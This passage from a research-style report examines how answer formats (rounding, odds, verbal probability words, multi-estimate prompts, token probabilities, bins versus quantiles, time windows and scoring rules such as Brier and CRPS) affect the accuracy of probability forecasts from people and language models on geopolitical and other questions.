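The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores were already close to zero, so small changes were large in percentage terms. Their median loss on seven equal ranges was 10.2%. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the study with 764,448 forecasts, got similar results, and rounding to the official scale made the forecasts worse on 72% of its questions. Nobody in the tournament answered in words or on a coarse scale, so the study measures the accuracy lost by rounding but can't show how people would have forecast in another format.

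Rounding worsened scores most near 0% and 100%. With seven equal ranges, the superforecasters' scores became 86% worse on average for forecasts in the lowest and highest ranges, but less than 2% worse for those around 50%. The scoring formula explains much of this. Rounding a correct forecast p to f adds (f − p)² to the expected score, which is p(1 − p) without rounding. That starting score is tiny when p is near 0 or 1, so the same rounding error increases it by a much larger percentage.

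| Correct forecast | Rounded to | Expected Brier score before | Increase in Brier score | Loss in log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (an invasion) | 7% | 0.0099 | 0.0036, or 36% | 0.042 |
| 44% (a close election) | 50% | 0.2464 | 0.0036, or 1.5% | 0.007 |
| 1% (an invasion) | 0% | 0.0099 | 0.0001, or 1% | Infinite |

The first two forecasts each move by six points. An insurer who relied on the first would charge seven times too much for war risk, while someone betting on the election would be off by about a seventh. The lowest of the seven ranges includes both 0.5% and 10%, so it doesn't distinguish between risks that differ by a factor of twenty. In the middle range, about 43% to 57%, the highest probability is only 1.3 times the lowest.

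The last row shows that rounding 1% down to 0% barely worsens the Brier score, but the log score becomes infinitely bad as soon as one such invasion happens. A benchmark that uses only the Brier score could easily miss this kind of rounding.

More decimals don't help every forecaster, though. Across all the people in the tournament, rounding forecasts in the two extreme ranges improved the Brier score by 0.5% and the log score by 7.5% on the median question. These people were often overconfident, and rounding made their forecasts less extreme. Asking a model for tenths of a percent is worthwhile only if it can distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk. Anyone with a large set of scored model forecasts could test this by rounding them and seeing whether the scores get worse.

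### Odds

Odds make small probabilities easier to write. "1 in 5,000" is easier to grasp than 0.02%, and going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 is as easy to express as going from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. A program can convert "1 in X" to 1/X, but betting odds of "X to 1 against" convert to 1/(X + 1). Confusing the two makes little difference at 20, where "1 in 20" is 5% and "20 to 1 against" is 4.8%, but it matters more at 2, where "1 in 2" is 50% and "2 to 1 against" is 33%.

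The answer format may also change what people think they are being asked. The Forecasting Research Institute found an example in surveys connected with its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 912 college graduates for the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. When a follow-up survey asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

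The odds format may not explain the whole drop. The follow-up survey also gave people examples of known probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president, and these may have lowered the answers by themselves. The wording "1 in X" also suggests that the event is rare, since even X = 2 means 50%. A cleaner experiment would combine each format with each kind of example, so that some people gave percentages after reading about lightning and others gave odds after reading about coin tosses and dice.

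The survey doesn't show which medians were closer to the truth, either. In comments under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a member of the institute's staff said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The staff member expected a smaller effect among the tournament's experts, who mostly had settled views on the subject, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even if the effect fell from a factor of 750,000 to a factor of 100, it would still be very large.

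Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the institute, that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but tend to overestimate them when a question makes them think about the event. The institute planned to try asking for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. It also planned to test forecasters in simulated worlds where the true probability is known.

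All these respondents were people. A language model might react to odds in the same way, since it learned from text in which people mostly use "1 in a million" for remote risks and percentages for elections. Or it might convert one format into the other, which is easy arithmetic. Until someone tests this on questions about invasions or coups, it would be unwise to compare one model's odds with another model's percentages.

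### Words such as "unlikely"

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance". Friedman and colleagues recount that the report's author meant "not too good", while Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

A forecast given in words can go wrong when the forecaster picks a word and again when someone turns that word back into a number. A fixed scale that assigns each word a range of probabilities helps only if readers follow it. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that readers' interpretations matched such a scale better when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone.

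Petridis and colleagues tested how 19 language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.5 and several small open models, interpret eleven probability expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model ten times per expression for the probability, from 0 to 100, that "the event described by the word" would happen. The prompt named no actual event, geopolitical or otherwise. They then compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of human readers.

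The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, the models' numbers were generally higher. The gap was largest for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people put at about 37%. Some people put it near zero and others near 50%. The gap also seemed slightly larger for negative words like "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the evidence for this was weak.

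If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, the percentages assigned to them would add up to 100. They added up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people. For "probable" and "improbable", the sums were 91 and 84. So a forecaster who calls an event unlikely and its opposite likely can fail a negation check once someone converts the words to percentages, even if the forecaster chose the words consistently.

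When the prompt also asked for a short explanation, each model's answers varied less from run to run, but answers from different models differed more. Part of the gap between two models' forecasts may come from how they interpret the scale, and that part would change with the prompt.

The researchers also tested the conversion in both directions. They gave a model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a new session what number the word meant. Each model did this five times for each of 30 numbers. Some loss is unavoidable, because even a perfectly consistent model that divided the scale evenly among five phrases would be about 5 points off on average. After allowing for this, most models did well, especially the most capable ones, but a few did no better than chance.

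These results are probably a best case. Petridis and colleagues cite an experiment by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same probability word a higher number when it was attached to a statement they judged true than to one they judged false. People did this too, but much less. If that holds for geopolitical statements, a model that reads an analyst's report calling an invasion "unlikely" will partly replace the analyst's estimate with its own.

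Older models' readings of probability words matched people's less closely. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Llama 2 models and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.0 with a survey of 123 people. The test covered 17 expressions in short, everyday contexts. GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's on 12 of them, with medians 15 points apart for "likely" and 10 points apart for "unlikely". Some answers also varied widely with the prompt's language; for example, GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts, and GPT-3.5's by 65.

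Tang and colleagues also gave 20 measurements, such as heights, to GPT-4 and asked it to describe the chance that the next one would fall below a certain value, using phrases from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". GPT-4 did better than chance on all four measures of consistency, but it was far from perfect. It sometimes kept using the same phrase when its answers should have become more and more certain. Telling it to reason step by step clearly helped on only one of the four measures.

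Words seem to have few advantages for forecasts that will be scored. A percentage avoids both conversions, and a program can add a word afterwards for human readers.

### Grids and five estimates in one answer

A fixed grid allows only a few answers, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 7. Neighbouring answers on that grid are about 14 percentage points apart, so a 5% risk rounds to zero. A less restrictive scale allows decimals but ends at an unusual number, such as 13 instead of 100. This might stop a model from copying a percentage out of the question.

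*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested both kinds of scale and a format that asks for several estimates in one answer. In the basic version of that format, the model writes five percentages and weights each by how likely it considers that estimate, and a program calculates the weighted average. None of the tasks was about geopolitics. Most had invented or everyday content, and many had a correct answer that a model could calculate.

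In one example, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read about a man who spends his weekends birdwatching and estimated the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked for a single number. When asked for five numbers, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%, so the format made almost no difference here.

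When a model gives five numbers in one answer, it writes each with the earlier ones in its context, so they are much less independent than the five separate runs that Metaculus's bots combine. The five numbers are alternative estimates of a single probability, whereas a forecast distribution covers the possible values of a quantity such as a casualty count.

The first stage used GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-OSS-120B, the small open model Qwen3-8B, and Gemini 3.8 Flash with low and high reasoning settings. Jhang chose 45 statistical tests in advance, some about the models' biases in general and others about the effect of the format. Eleven showed an effect that held up after allowing for missing answers. Only one of these effects was clearly larger than the minimum size Jhang had decided would matter, and in that case the five-estimate format made things worse.

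Asking GPT-OSS-120B for five estimates increased its average error by 10.7 points when it had already learned that an event had occurred and then had to give its probability, for which the right answer is 100%. One possible reason is that no estimate can go above 100%, so any spread among the five lowers their average. Near 0%, the same effect could inflate forecasts of invasions and coups. But the effect isn't universal, because the five-estimate format reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error on the same task by 4.2 points.

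The format's effect on anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number in the prompt, also depended on the model. Jhang measured this with an index that is 0 if the number has no effect and 1 if the answer moves in full proportion to it. Asking for five estimates reduced Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.04 to 0.20.

A later stage tested the effects of asking for several estimates and asking for weights separately. It averaged results from four models run without extended reasoning: Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemma 4 26B, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super and Spark X2.6. One kind of task gave a base rate and the accuracy of a piece of evidence, and the model had to combine them as Bayes' theorem requires. For example, if 1% of cases are positive and a test detects 90% of them but also flags 10% of the others, a flagged case has an 8.3% chance of being positive. The other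 kind gave success rates for two groups and asked for the overall rate. Half of these questions stated failure rates instead, which shouldn't change the answer. The table's figures are in percentage points, and lower is better.

| Answer format | Error on base-rate tasks | Error on two-group tasks | Gap between success and failure wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
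| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |
| One estimate after working through the arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Asking for several estimates nearly eliminated errors on the two-group tasks but increased them on the base-rate tasks. Asking for weights as well increased errors on both kinds of task. The request for weights must have changed the estimates themselves, because taking a plain average of the same estimates instead of a weighted one changed the errors by less than 0.1 points.

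Working out the answer helped much more than any change to the answer format. But this may not hold for geopolitical questions, where a model rarely has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate to put into a formula.

Unusual scales did no better. In an experiment with the same four models, ending the scale at 13 or 15 instead of 100 increased the average error on base-rate tasks by about 7 points when the question used percentages, and by 8 to 12 points when it used frequencies such as "100 out of 10,000". In the version with percentages, the share of answers that exactly matched a number in the question fell from 31% on the 0–100 scale to under 2% on the shorter scales. That may only be because a model can't write "80" on a scale that stops at 13. When Jhang converted all the answers back to percentages, the share that matched did not detectably differ between scales.

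Asking for several estimates on a coarse scale can be especially bad for accuracy. In a small pilot, Jhang required five different whole numbers from 0 to 7, and GPT-4o-mini's average error more than doubled, from 6 to 14 points. The lowest possible answers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, whose unweighted average is 2 out of 7, or 29%, so a model can't express that an event is unlikely unless it puts nearly all the weight on 0.

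Jhang's early experiments suggested that it would help to have the model give one estimate first and then list the others in ascending order. This made the answers more complete. The share of Nemotron's answers with only one line, when the prompt asked for five, fell from 79% to 7%. But when Jhang tested the two changes in a larger, preregistered experiment, neither improved the results across the four models.

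### Token probabilities

All the formats so far rely on what the model writes. The alternative is to look at the probabilities it calculates for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A researcher asks whether an invasion will happen, tells the model to answer Yes or No, and reads the probability of each word before the model produces either. The usual formula is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

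In the first table, "Yes" had a probability of 0.03 and "No" had 0.72, which gives 4% if only those two are counted. The remaining 0.25 belonged to other openings, such as "It", "Unlikely" or "no" in lower case. Some of these lead to the same answer as "No", so leaving them out can distort the result. But counting the other openings correctly is hard, because a sentence that starts with "It" could end either way.

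In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) make the more basic objection that token probabilities describe which text is likely to come next, while a forecaster wants to know which event is likely to happen. The two differ because people don't write about events in proportion to how often they occur. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Similarly, newspapers report invasions at length and publish very little about countries that stay at peace.

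Later training pushes token probabilities in another direction, towards 0 or 1. Wagner and Abend give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that always answers "heads" is right 60% of the time, while one that answers "heads" with a probability of 60% is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Training that rewards correct answers therefore favours putting all the probability on "heads". By the same logic, if an invasion has a 10% chance, a model trained to answer Yes or No correctly should put all the probability on "No". Its token probability for "Yes" would then be zero, which would be right for the task it was trained on.

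In practice, developers usually include a penalty to keep the model close to what it learned from the original text. The final token probability lies somewhere between the habits of writers and the certainty that rewards encourage, and nothing ties it to the chance of the event. Wagner and Abend conclude that, unless someone trains a separate estimator, the sound method is to have the model state the probability in its answer. The model's task is then to get that probability right.

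This is a good argument about what the two numbers mean, but it doesn't show that stated probabilities are more accurate. A stated "10%" is also text, and a model may write it because people often write "10%". Some evidence favours token probabilities. Petridis and colleagues cite a review by Steyvers and Peters, which found that the confidence models state in words is less reliable and more often too high than the confidence recoverable from their token probabilities. They also cite work by Tanneru and colleagues in which models stated almost full confidence whether or not their answers were correct.

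Those findings concern confidence in answers that are already right or wrong, such as the capital of a country. If a model splits its probability between two cities, it probably lacks the information to answer, so the split is useful to see. In a forecast, however, even a model with complete information about the present might have to give an invasion a 10% chance. The evidence that token probabilities can reveal missing knowledge is therefore only indirect support for using them as forecasts.

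A single reading of a token probability has many decimals and no sampling variation, so it can reveal small effects of wording that a model's rounding to the nearest 5% would hide. Armstrong used the log-odds of "Yes" to measure how one answer affected the next. Token probabilities may also rank events well by likelihood even when they are too high or too low overall, and recalibrating them on past outcomes could then correct this.

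Token probabilities are less useful for models that reason in writing before they answer. By the time such a model reaches "Yes" or "No", it has often already stated its conclusion, so the probability of "Yes" is close to 0 or 1. A researcher would have to repeat the whole process, including the reasoning, many times and count the answers, as with commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities. Counting works poorly for rare events. If a model answers "No" in all of 100 runs, its probability of answering "Yes" could still be as high as about 3%.

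A compromise is to ask for a percentage and average the possible answers, weighted by their token probabilities. If a model gives "5%" a probability of 0.5, "10%" a probability of 0.3 and "15%" a probability of 0.2, the average is 8.5%. This keeps the question about the event, as Wagner and Abend recommend, and recovers some of the detail that rounding removes. It still requires access to the model's token probabilities, and the program that calculates the average has to account for some models splitting numbers into several tokens.

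## Yes/no, multiple-choice, date and quantity questions

In the Aegean example, the user who asked the model to divide 100% among three outcomes got 11% for military deaths, while the user who asked a yes/no question got 4%. Both asked for percentages, so the answer format was the same, but the type of question was different. They could also have asked when the next death would happen, or how many people would die.

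### One uncertainty in four forms

The table puts the Aegean risk in four forms, with invented answers.

| Type | Question | Answer | Implied chance of a death before 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Will fighting between Greece and Turkey kill a service member before 1 July 2027? | 4% | 4% |
| Options | How many will it kill by then: 0, 1–9, 10–99, or 100 or more? | 90%, 7%, 2%, 1% | 10% |
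| Date | By what date will there be a 5%, 25% and 50% chance of a first death? | 1 July 2027, 2031, 2040 | 5% |
| Quantity | What are the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles for the number of deaths by then? | 0, 3, 40 | More than 10% |

In the last row, a 90th percentile of 3 means that the chance of two deaths or fewer is below 90%. The chance of three or more is therefore above 10%, which contradicts the 4% in the first row. Checks like this extend the earlier rule about stricter thresholds. They work in only one direction, because a distribution over deaths implies an answer to every yes/no question about the number, but one yes/no answer reveals little about the distribution.

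When a question lists several options, forecasters need a rule for what the probabilities add up to. *LEAP* (2026), a paper on combining evidence in forecasts, separates lists where exactly one option can come true, such as the winner of an election, from lists where several can, such as the countries that will recognise a new government. The probabilities have to add up to 100% only for the first kind. The prompt in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) asks for a number between 0 and 1 for each outcome in a prediction market and sets no total. The prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026) requires a total of 1, and the system in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) caps the total at 100%. If a model's forecasts for five candidates add up to 130% and a program scales them down to 100%, a 26% forecast becomes 20% with no new output from the model.

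Many researchers split lists of options into separate yes/no questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most types of question can be converted to yes/no form fairly easily, but leaves open whether models would learn more from training directly on multiple-choice and quantity questions.

A model's Yes or No answer can also contradict the probability it gives. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) asked three OpenAI models whether business model A is better than business model B, 20 times in each of three formats. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered No when limited to Yes or No, but leaned towards Yes on five-point and 0–100 scales. The newer o4-mini was fairly consistent. The test used a single artificial judgement, not a forecast, so it shows only that such contradictions can happen.

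### Why more options can mean more probability

People tend to think an event is more likely when a question spells out the ways it could happen. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes an experiment by Rottenstreich and Tversky in which people gave a higher probability to death by murder when the question split it into murder by a stranger and murder by an acquaintance.

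Tversky and Koehler had proposed an explanation in 1994, called support theory. It says that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description A has some support s(A), meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A against an alternative B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Splitting A into parts draws attention to each part, so the parts together have at least as much support as A. Suppose "military deaths in the Aegean" has a support of 1 and "no deaths" has 24, which gives deaths a probability of 1/25, or 4%. If we split deaths into "a pilot dies in a collision", "a clash at sea" and "any other fatal incident", with supports of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, their total support is 2 and the probability rises to 2/26, or 7.7%.

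There is a second reason to expect this, which psychologists call partition dependence. Someone faced with n options may start by giving each one an equal share and then not move far enough from it. If k of the n options belong to the outcome, the evidence supports a probability p, and the person leaves a weight w on the equal split, the forecast is

f = w × k/n + (1 − w) × p.

With p at 4% and w at only 10%, the forecast for deaths is 8.6% when the options are "deaths" and "no deaths". Splitting "deaths" into three ranges, which makes four options in all, raises the total forecast for deaths to 11.1%. Splitting "no deaths" into three instead lowers it to 6.1%. Whoever writes the options can therefore move the forecast by five points without adding any information. The prompt in *AlphaBet* includes a warning against a "reflexive uniform split", but the warning is not evidence that models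 have this habit.

Random noise could have a similar effect. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) defends a kind of model in which people count the evidence for an event but misread each item with a small probability d, so their average estimate is (1 − 2d)p + d. If they judge n parts of the event separately, the total is (1 − 2d)p + nd, which grows with every split. With d at 2%, the 4% risk becomes 5.8% as a single event and 9.8% in three parts. The formula also implies that estimates for an event and its opposite add up to 100% on average, as people's tend to. Memory models that only push estimates up can't explain this.

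Language models may not follow the human pattern. In the test described earlier, the sum of GPT-5.1's forecasts for an event and its negation was off from 100% by about 22 points. But *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models of the time broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors. When the models were asked about the same event repeatedly, their answers, like people's, varied most for events they considered neither very likely nor very unlikely.

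There appears to be no published test of support theory or partition dependence in language models on geopolitical questions. The closest is the stock-return experiment by Andrews and Sarkar. In their example of a guaranteed profit, the combined range got a higher probability than its two parts added together, which is the opposite of what support theory predicts. But they chose that example because it was especially inconsistent, and they don't report whether this pattern or its reverse was more common.

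The order of the options may matter as well. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) tested models with prompts stating that outcomes with meaningless labels, such as "A" and "B", were equally likely. The models answered correctly when asked directly how likely the outcomes were, but their token probabilities often favoured the first option. Mistral Large gave "A" a probability as high as 81%, though the correct figure was never above 50%. These questions were also artificial, but shuffling the options between runs is an easy precaution for political questions.

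### A forecast needs a time window

Suppose the risk of an invasion is a constant 10% a year. The chance of a year without one is 0.9, so the chance of half a year without one is √0.9, or 0.949, and the six-month risk is 5.1%. If p is the risk for one year, the risk over t years is

1 − (1 − p)^t.

| Window | Risk |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.9% |
| 3 months | 2.6% |
| 6 months | 5.1% |
| 1 year | 10% |
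| 2 years | 19% |
| 5 years | 41% |
| 10 years | 65% |

A model that ignores the window and also answers 10% for six months is 4.9 points too high. This error nearly doubles the estimated risk but adds only about 0.0024 to the model's expected Brier score. The answer also passes the usual check, which requires only that the forecast for the shorter window be no higher than the forecast for the longer one. Yet together the two forecasts imply that an invasion can't happen in the second half of the year. If 10% is instead right for six months, the forecast for the year should be 19%.

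Halving a yearly risk to get the six-month risk is accurate only when the risk is small. A risk of 80% a year is 55% over six months, while halving gives 40%. Short windows also magnify rounding. A monthly forecast of 0.9% that is rounded up to 1% implies 11.4% a year, and a monthly forecast of 3% implies 31%.

The same arithmetic connects yes/no questions to dates. At a constant risk of 10% a year, an invasion is more likely than not to happen within about 6.6 years. A median date two years away implies a risk of about 29% a year, even if the model gives a different figure when asked for the yearly risk directly. A single date is a poor answer for an event that may never happen, so it is better to ask for the probability that it will happen by each of several dates.

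All this assumes that the risk stays constant, and often it doesn't. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) distinguishes events that can happen at any time from events with a scheduled date. If a parliament will vote on a treaty in March and never again, moving the deadline from April to September should not change the forecast. Unscheduled events, such as border clashes or coups, are therefore needed to test fairly whether models respond to the time window.

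Nobody seems to have published such a test for language models on geopolitical questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that expert human forecasters tend to be more sensitive than others to a question's scope, which includes its time window, but it doesn't measure this in the models. Andrews and Sarkar varied how far ahead GPT-OSS-120B had to forecast. Its forecasts of a single day's stock return were three to four times as inconsistent when that day was two, five or ten years away as when it was the next day. But every window was one day long, so they didn't test the effect of window length.

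Unscheduled events also complicate scoring, because a question with a deadline can resolve Yes early but can resolve No only at the end. If 10% is the right forecast for each of 100 one-year questions, about five will have resolved after six months, all of them Yes. A forecaster who correctly answered 10% will then have a Brier score of 0.81, which will fall to about 0.09 by the end of the year. Evaluators should wait until the whole batch has closed before comparing models, because earlier comparisons will favor the model that gives the highest probabilities.

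### Rolling questions

Foretell, the forerunner of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, ran into the window problem with human forecasters. It asked whether Chinese forces would fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea by 30 September 2020. Foretell's *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* (2021) explains that the date was arbitrary, since the aim was to measure the general level of risk. A 10% forecast covered three months if made on 1 July but only two weeks if made on 15 September. At a constant rate, those forecasts imply yearly risks of about 34% and more than 90%. Averaging them would make no sense, and a forecaster who stayed at 10% from July to September would have been reporting a sharp rise in risk.

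A platform can solve this by asking about a fixed future period, such as September to February, and closing the question before the period starts, so that every forecast covers the same six months. But the platform then has to write a new question for every period, and Foretell was already on its fourth version.

Its solution was a single rolling question about "the next six months". A forecast made in month 1 covers months 2 to 7, and the platform scores it at the end of month 7 if no shooting has happened by then. If the first shooting comes in month 9, the forecasts from months 3 to 8 all resolve Yes at once, while those from months 1 and 2 have already resolved No.

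The format would suit language models well. Researchers could ask the question in the same words every month, with only the current date and the news changing, and compare models tested on different days. The drawback is that the six-month windows overlap. One incident decides six monthly forecasts, so those forecasts are far from independent tests, and ten years of monthly forecasts contain only 20 separate six-month periods.

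### Asking for bins or for quantiles

Foretell also changed how it asked about quantities. It used to divide the possible values into ranges, or bins, and ask for the probability of each. It changed the format out of concern that bins could bias forecasters, and that if they were badly chosen, most of the probability would fall into a single bin and the forecast would reveal very little. For each of several future periods, forecasters now give a middle estimate, a low value that the result has a 10% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. A program then fits a curve through the three points and converts it back into bins for scoring.

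Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared the two approaches with 1,147 people. One question was what the dollar would be worth in Russian roubles on 31 May 2024. In the probability format, people divided 100% among five bins, from "less than 80" to "greater than or equal to 95". In the quantile format, they gave the five values that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of being at or below.

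Quantile scores were much better than bin scores at identifying good forecasters. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 with quantiles and 0.26 with bins. Accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in people's earlier or later scores with quantiles, but 17% with bins. However, some people misunderstood the quantile format and gave values that went down when they should have gone up.

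The study shows that quantiles measure skill more reliably, not that they make people more accurate. Part of the advantage may come from the scoring rules, which also differed between the two formats. We don't know whether quantiles would separate good language models from bad ones as well as they separate people, but it is easy to spot when a model gives a 75th percentile lower than its median.

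### Tests with dates and quantities

*Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) presents FOReCAst, a benchmark of roughly 2,250 resolved Metaculus questions, of which 1,758 are yes/no questions, 349 are about quantities and 139 are about dates. Politics and geopolitics are the two most common topics. Each model had to give a single answer, and the researchers calculated its confidence from its token probabilities. They compared this with a confidence value based on the Metaculus crowd's final forecast, so their "Brier score" measures distance from the crowd rather than from the outcome.

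The 13 models tested were small, ranging from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. On yes/no questions, accuracy ranged from 21% to 67%, and neither larger nor newer models did consistently better. GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, was the most accurate. On date questions, every model had an average error between 0.87 and 1, where 1 is the worst possible.

These results don't establish that date questions are much harder than the other types. The scoring scale flattens so quickly that an answer 100 days off scores 0.99, barely better than an answer ten years off. Each model answered only 4 to 26 date questions, because the researchers excluded events from before its training data ended. The three types of question also cover different events, so differences in scores could come from the difficulty of the events rather than the type of question. These models are far weaker than the ones people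 now use for forecasting. Newer models could take the test, but many would have the answers in their training data.

The evidence on quantities is better. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions based on news from September 2025 to January 2026. The questions covered many subjects, not specifically geopolitics. The models could search older news articles, and had to give a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with ranges that contained the answer 79.1% of the time, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%.

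The ranges failed more often for large numbers. For most models, they contained over 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but under 65% of those above 100,000, which is the scale of refugee flows and large wars. Some of the questions also weren't really forecasts. One of the paper's examples is the yearly climate finance that rich countries would provide by 2035, which they had already agreed in November 2024. If the set contains many such questions, the ranges may be less reliable for real forecasts than the averages suggest.

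### Better on one threshold, worse on the whole distribution

A yes/no question about a quantity tests a forecast at one threshold, such as whether more than 40,000 refugees will cross a border next month. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, tests the whole distribution. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be z or less, and y is the actual value, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

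where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold, and lower is better.

The Brier score and CRPS can disagree about which forecast is better. Suppose one model gives equal chances to 30,000 and 60,000 refugees, while another gives 20% to 30,000, 40% to 60,000 and 40% to 500,000. The true number turns out to be 50,000. On the yes/no question of whether the number would exceed 40,000, the second model gave 80% and gets a Brier score of 0.04, far better than the first model's 0.25. But its CRPS is 77,600, far worse than the first model's 7,500. The yes/no question doesn't penalize the second model for giving 500,000 a 40% chance, because any number above 40,000 counts as a yes.

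Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found this pattern across 29 models from seven companies, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and asked each one for five quantiles per forecast. A positive correlation in the table means that more capable models tended to have a better CRPS.

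| Data | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth with a crash | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles cases 1928–1962, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
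| US measles cases 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

FreeCiv is a game in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, fight and conquer each other. Models read a report on the state of the game and forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or territory. For four kinds of quantity that often fall during a game, the correlation was −0.51 when forecasts were scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It became +0.50 when the researchers turned the same forecast quantiles into yes/no forecasts about whether the value would exceed the median outcome. The models' outputs were identical, so only the scoring can explain the reversal.

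The problem arises when growth accelerates and may suddenly stop. More capable models detect the acceleration and raise their 90th percentile to match, while their 10th percentile hardly moves. If the growth then stops, the high estimate is far above the outcome. When growth was steady, even a permanent drop didn't cause the problem, because extrapolating a straight line never produces errors that large. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1, larger model size and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant each increased the errors on simulated epidemics.

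Historical context didn't reliably help. When asked directly, four models identified the hyperinflations in 46 of 48 cases, but naming the country and period in the prompt left the correlation unchanged. For COVID-19, naming the country and start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. When forecasting prices in 1980s Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation but still followed the trend, giving median estimates about seven million times too high.

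More capable models still forecast growing crises better in some ways that matter, despite their worse average CRPS. CRPS is measured in the units of the quantity, so a few forecasts that are far too high can dominate a model's average. For measles 16 weeks ahead, the more capable models did better at all nine thresholds tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. Most of their loss must therefore come from implausibly high numbers above that range. Across all the models, only 21% of measles outcomes fell below the 90th-percentile forecast, when 90% should have, but the more capable models came closer to 90%.

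The choice of score should depend on what the forecast is for. An aid agency that wants to know whether arrivals will exceed a camp's capacity has good reason to prefer the more capable model, but that model could badly mislead an agency that sets its budget by the average of the whole distribution. Qin and Andriushchenko score the logarithms of the numbers, so a forecast ten times too high gets the same penalty whatever the size of the true number. This would reduce the effect of extremely high estimates.

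Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting CRPS or a log score alongside yes/no scores, or testing several high thresholds. ForecastBench and most other benchmarks use only yes/no questions, so they would miss the problem. None of the real-world data in the study was geopolitical. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation cases because the growth had ended, so the measles data are the best guide to how often the problem occurs. Refugee numbers and war deaths can also climb quickly and then fall after a ceasefire, so the same failure is plausible in forecasts of them, but nobody has tested this.

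## Instructions about how to reason

Telling a model how to reason can change its forecast, even when the event, resolution criteria and type of answer stay the same. Forecasting prompts often include long instructions of this kind, many of which come from research on good human forecasters. Researchers have tested dozens of them and found that hardly any reliably improve accuracy and a few clearly reduce it.

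### What forecasting prompts contain

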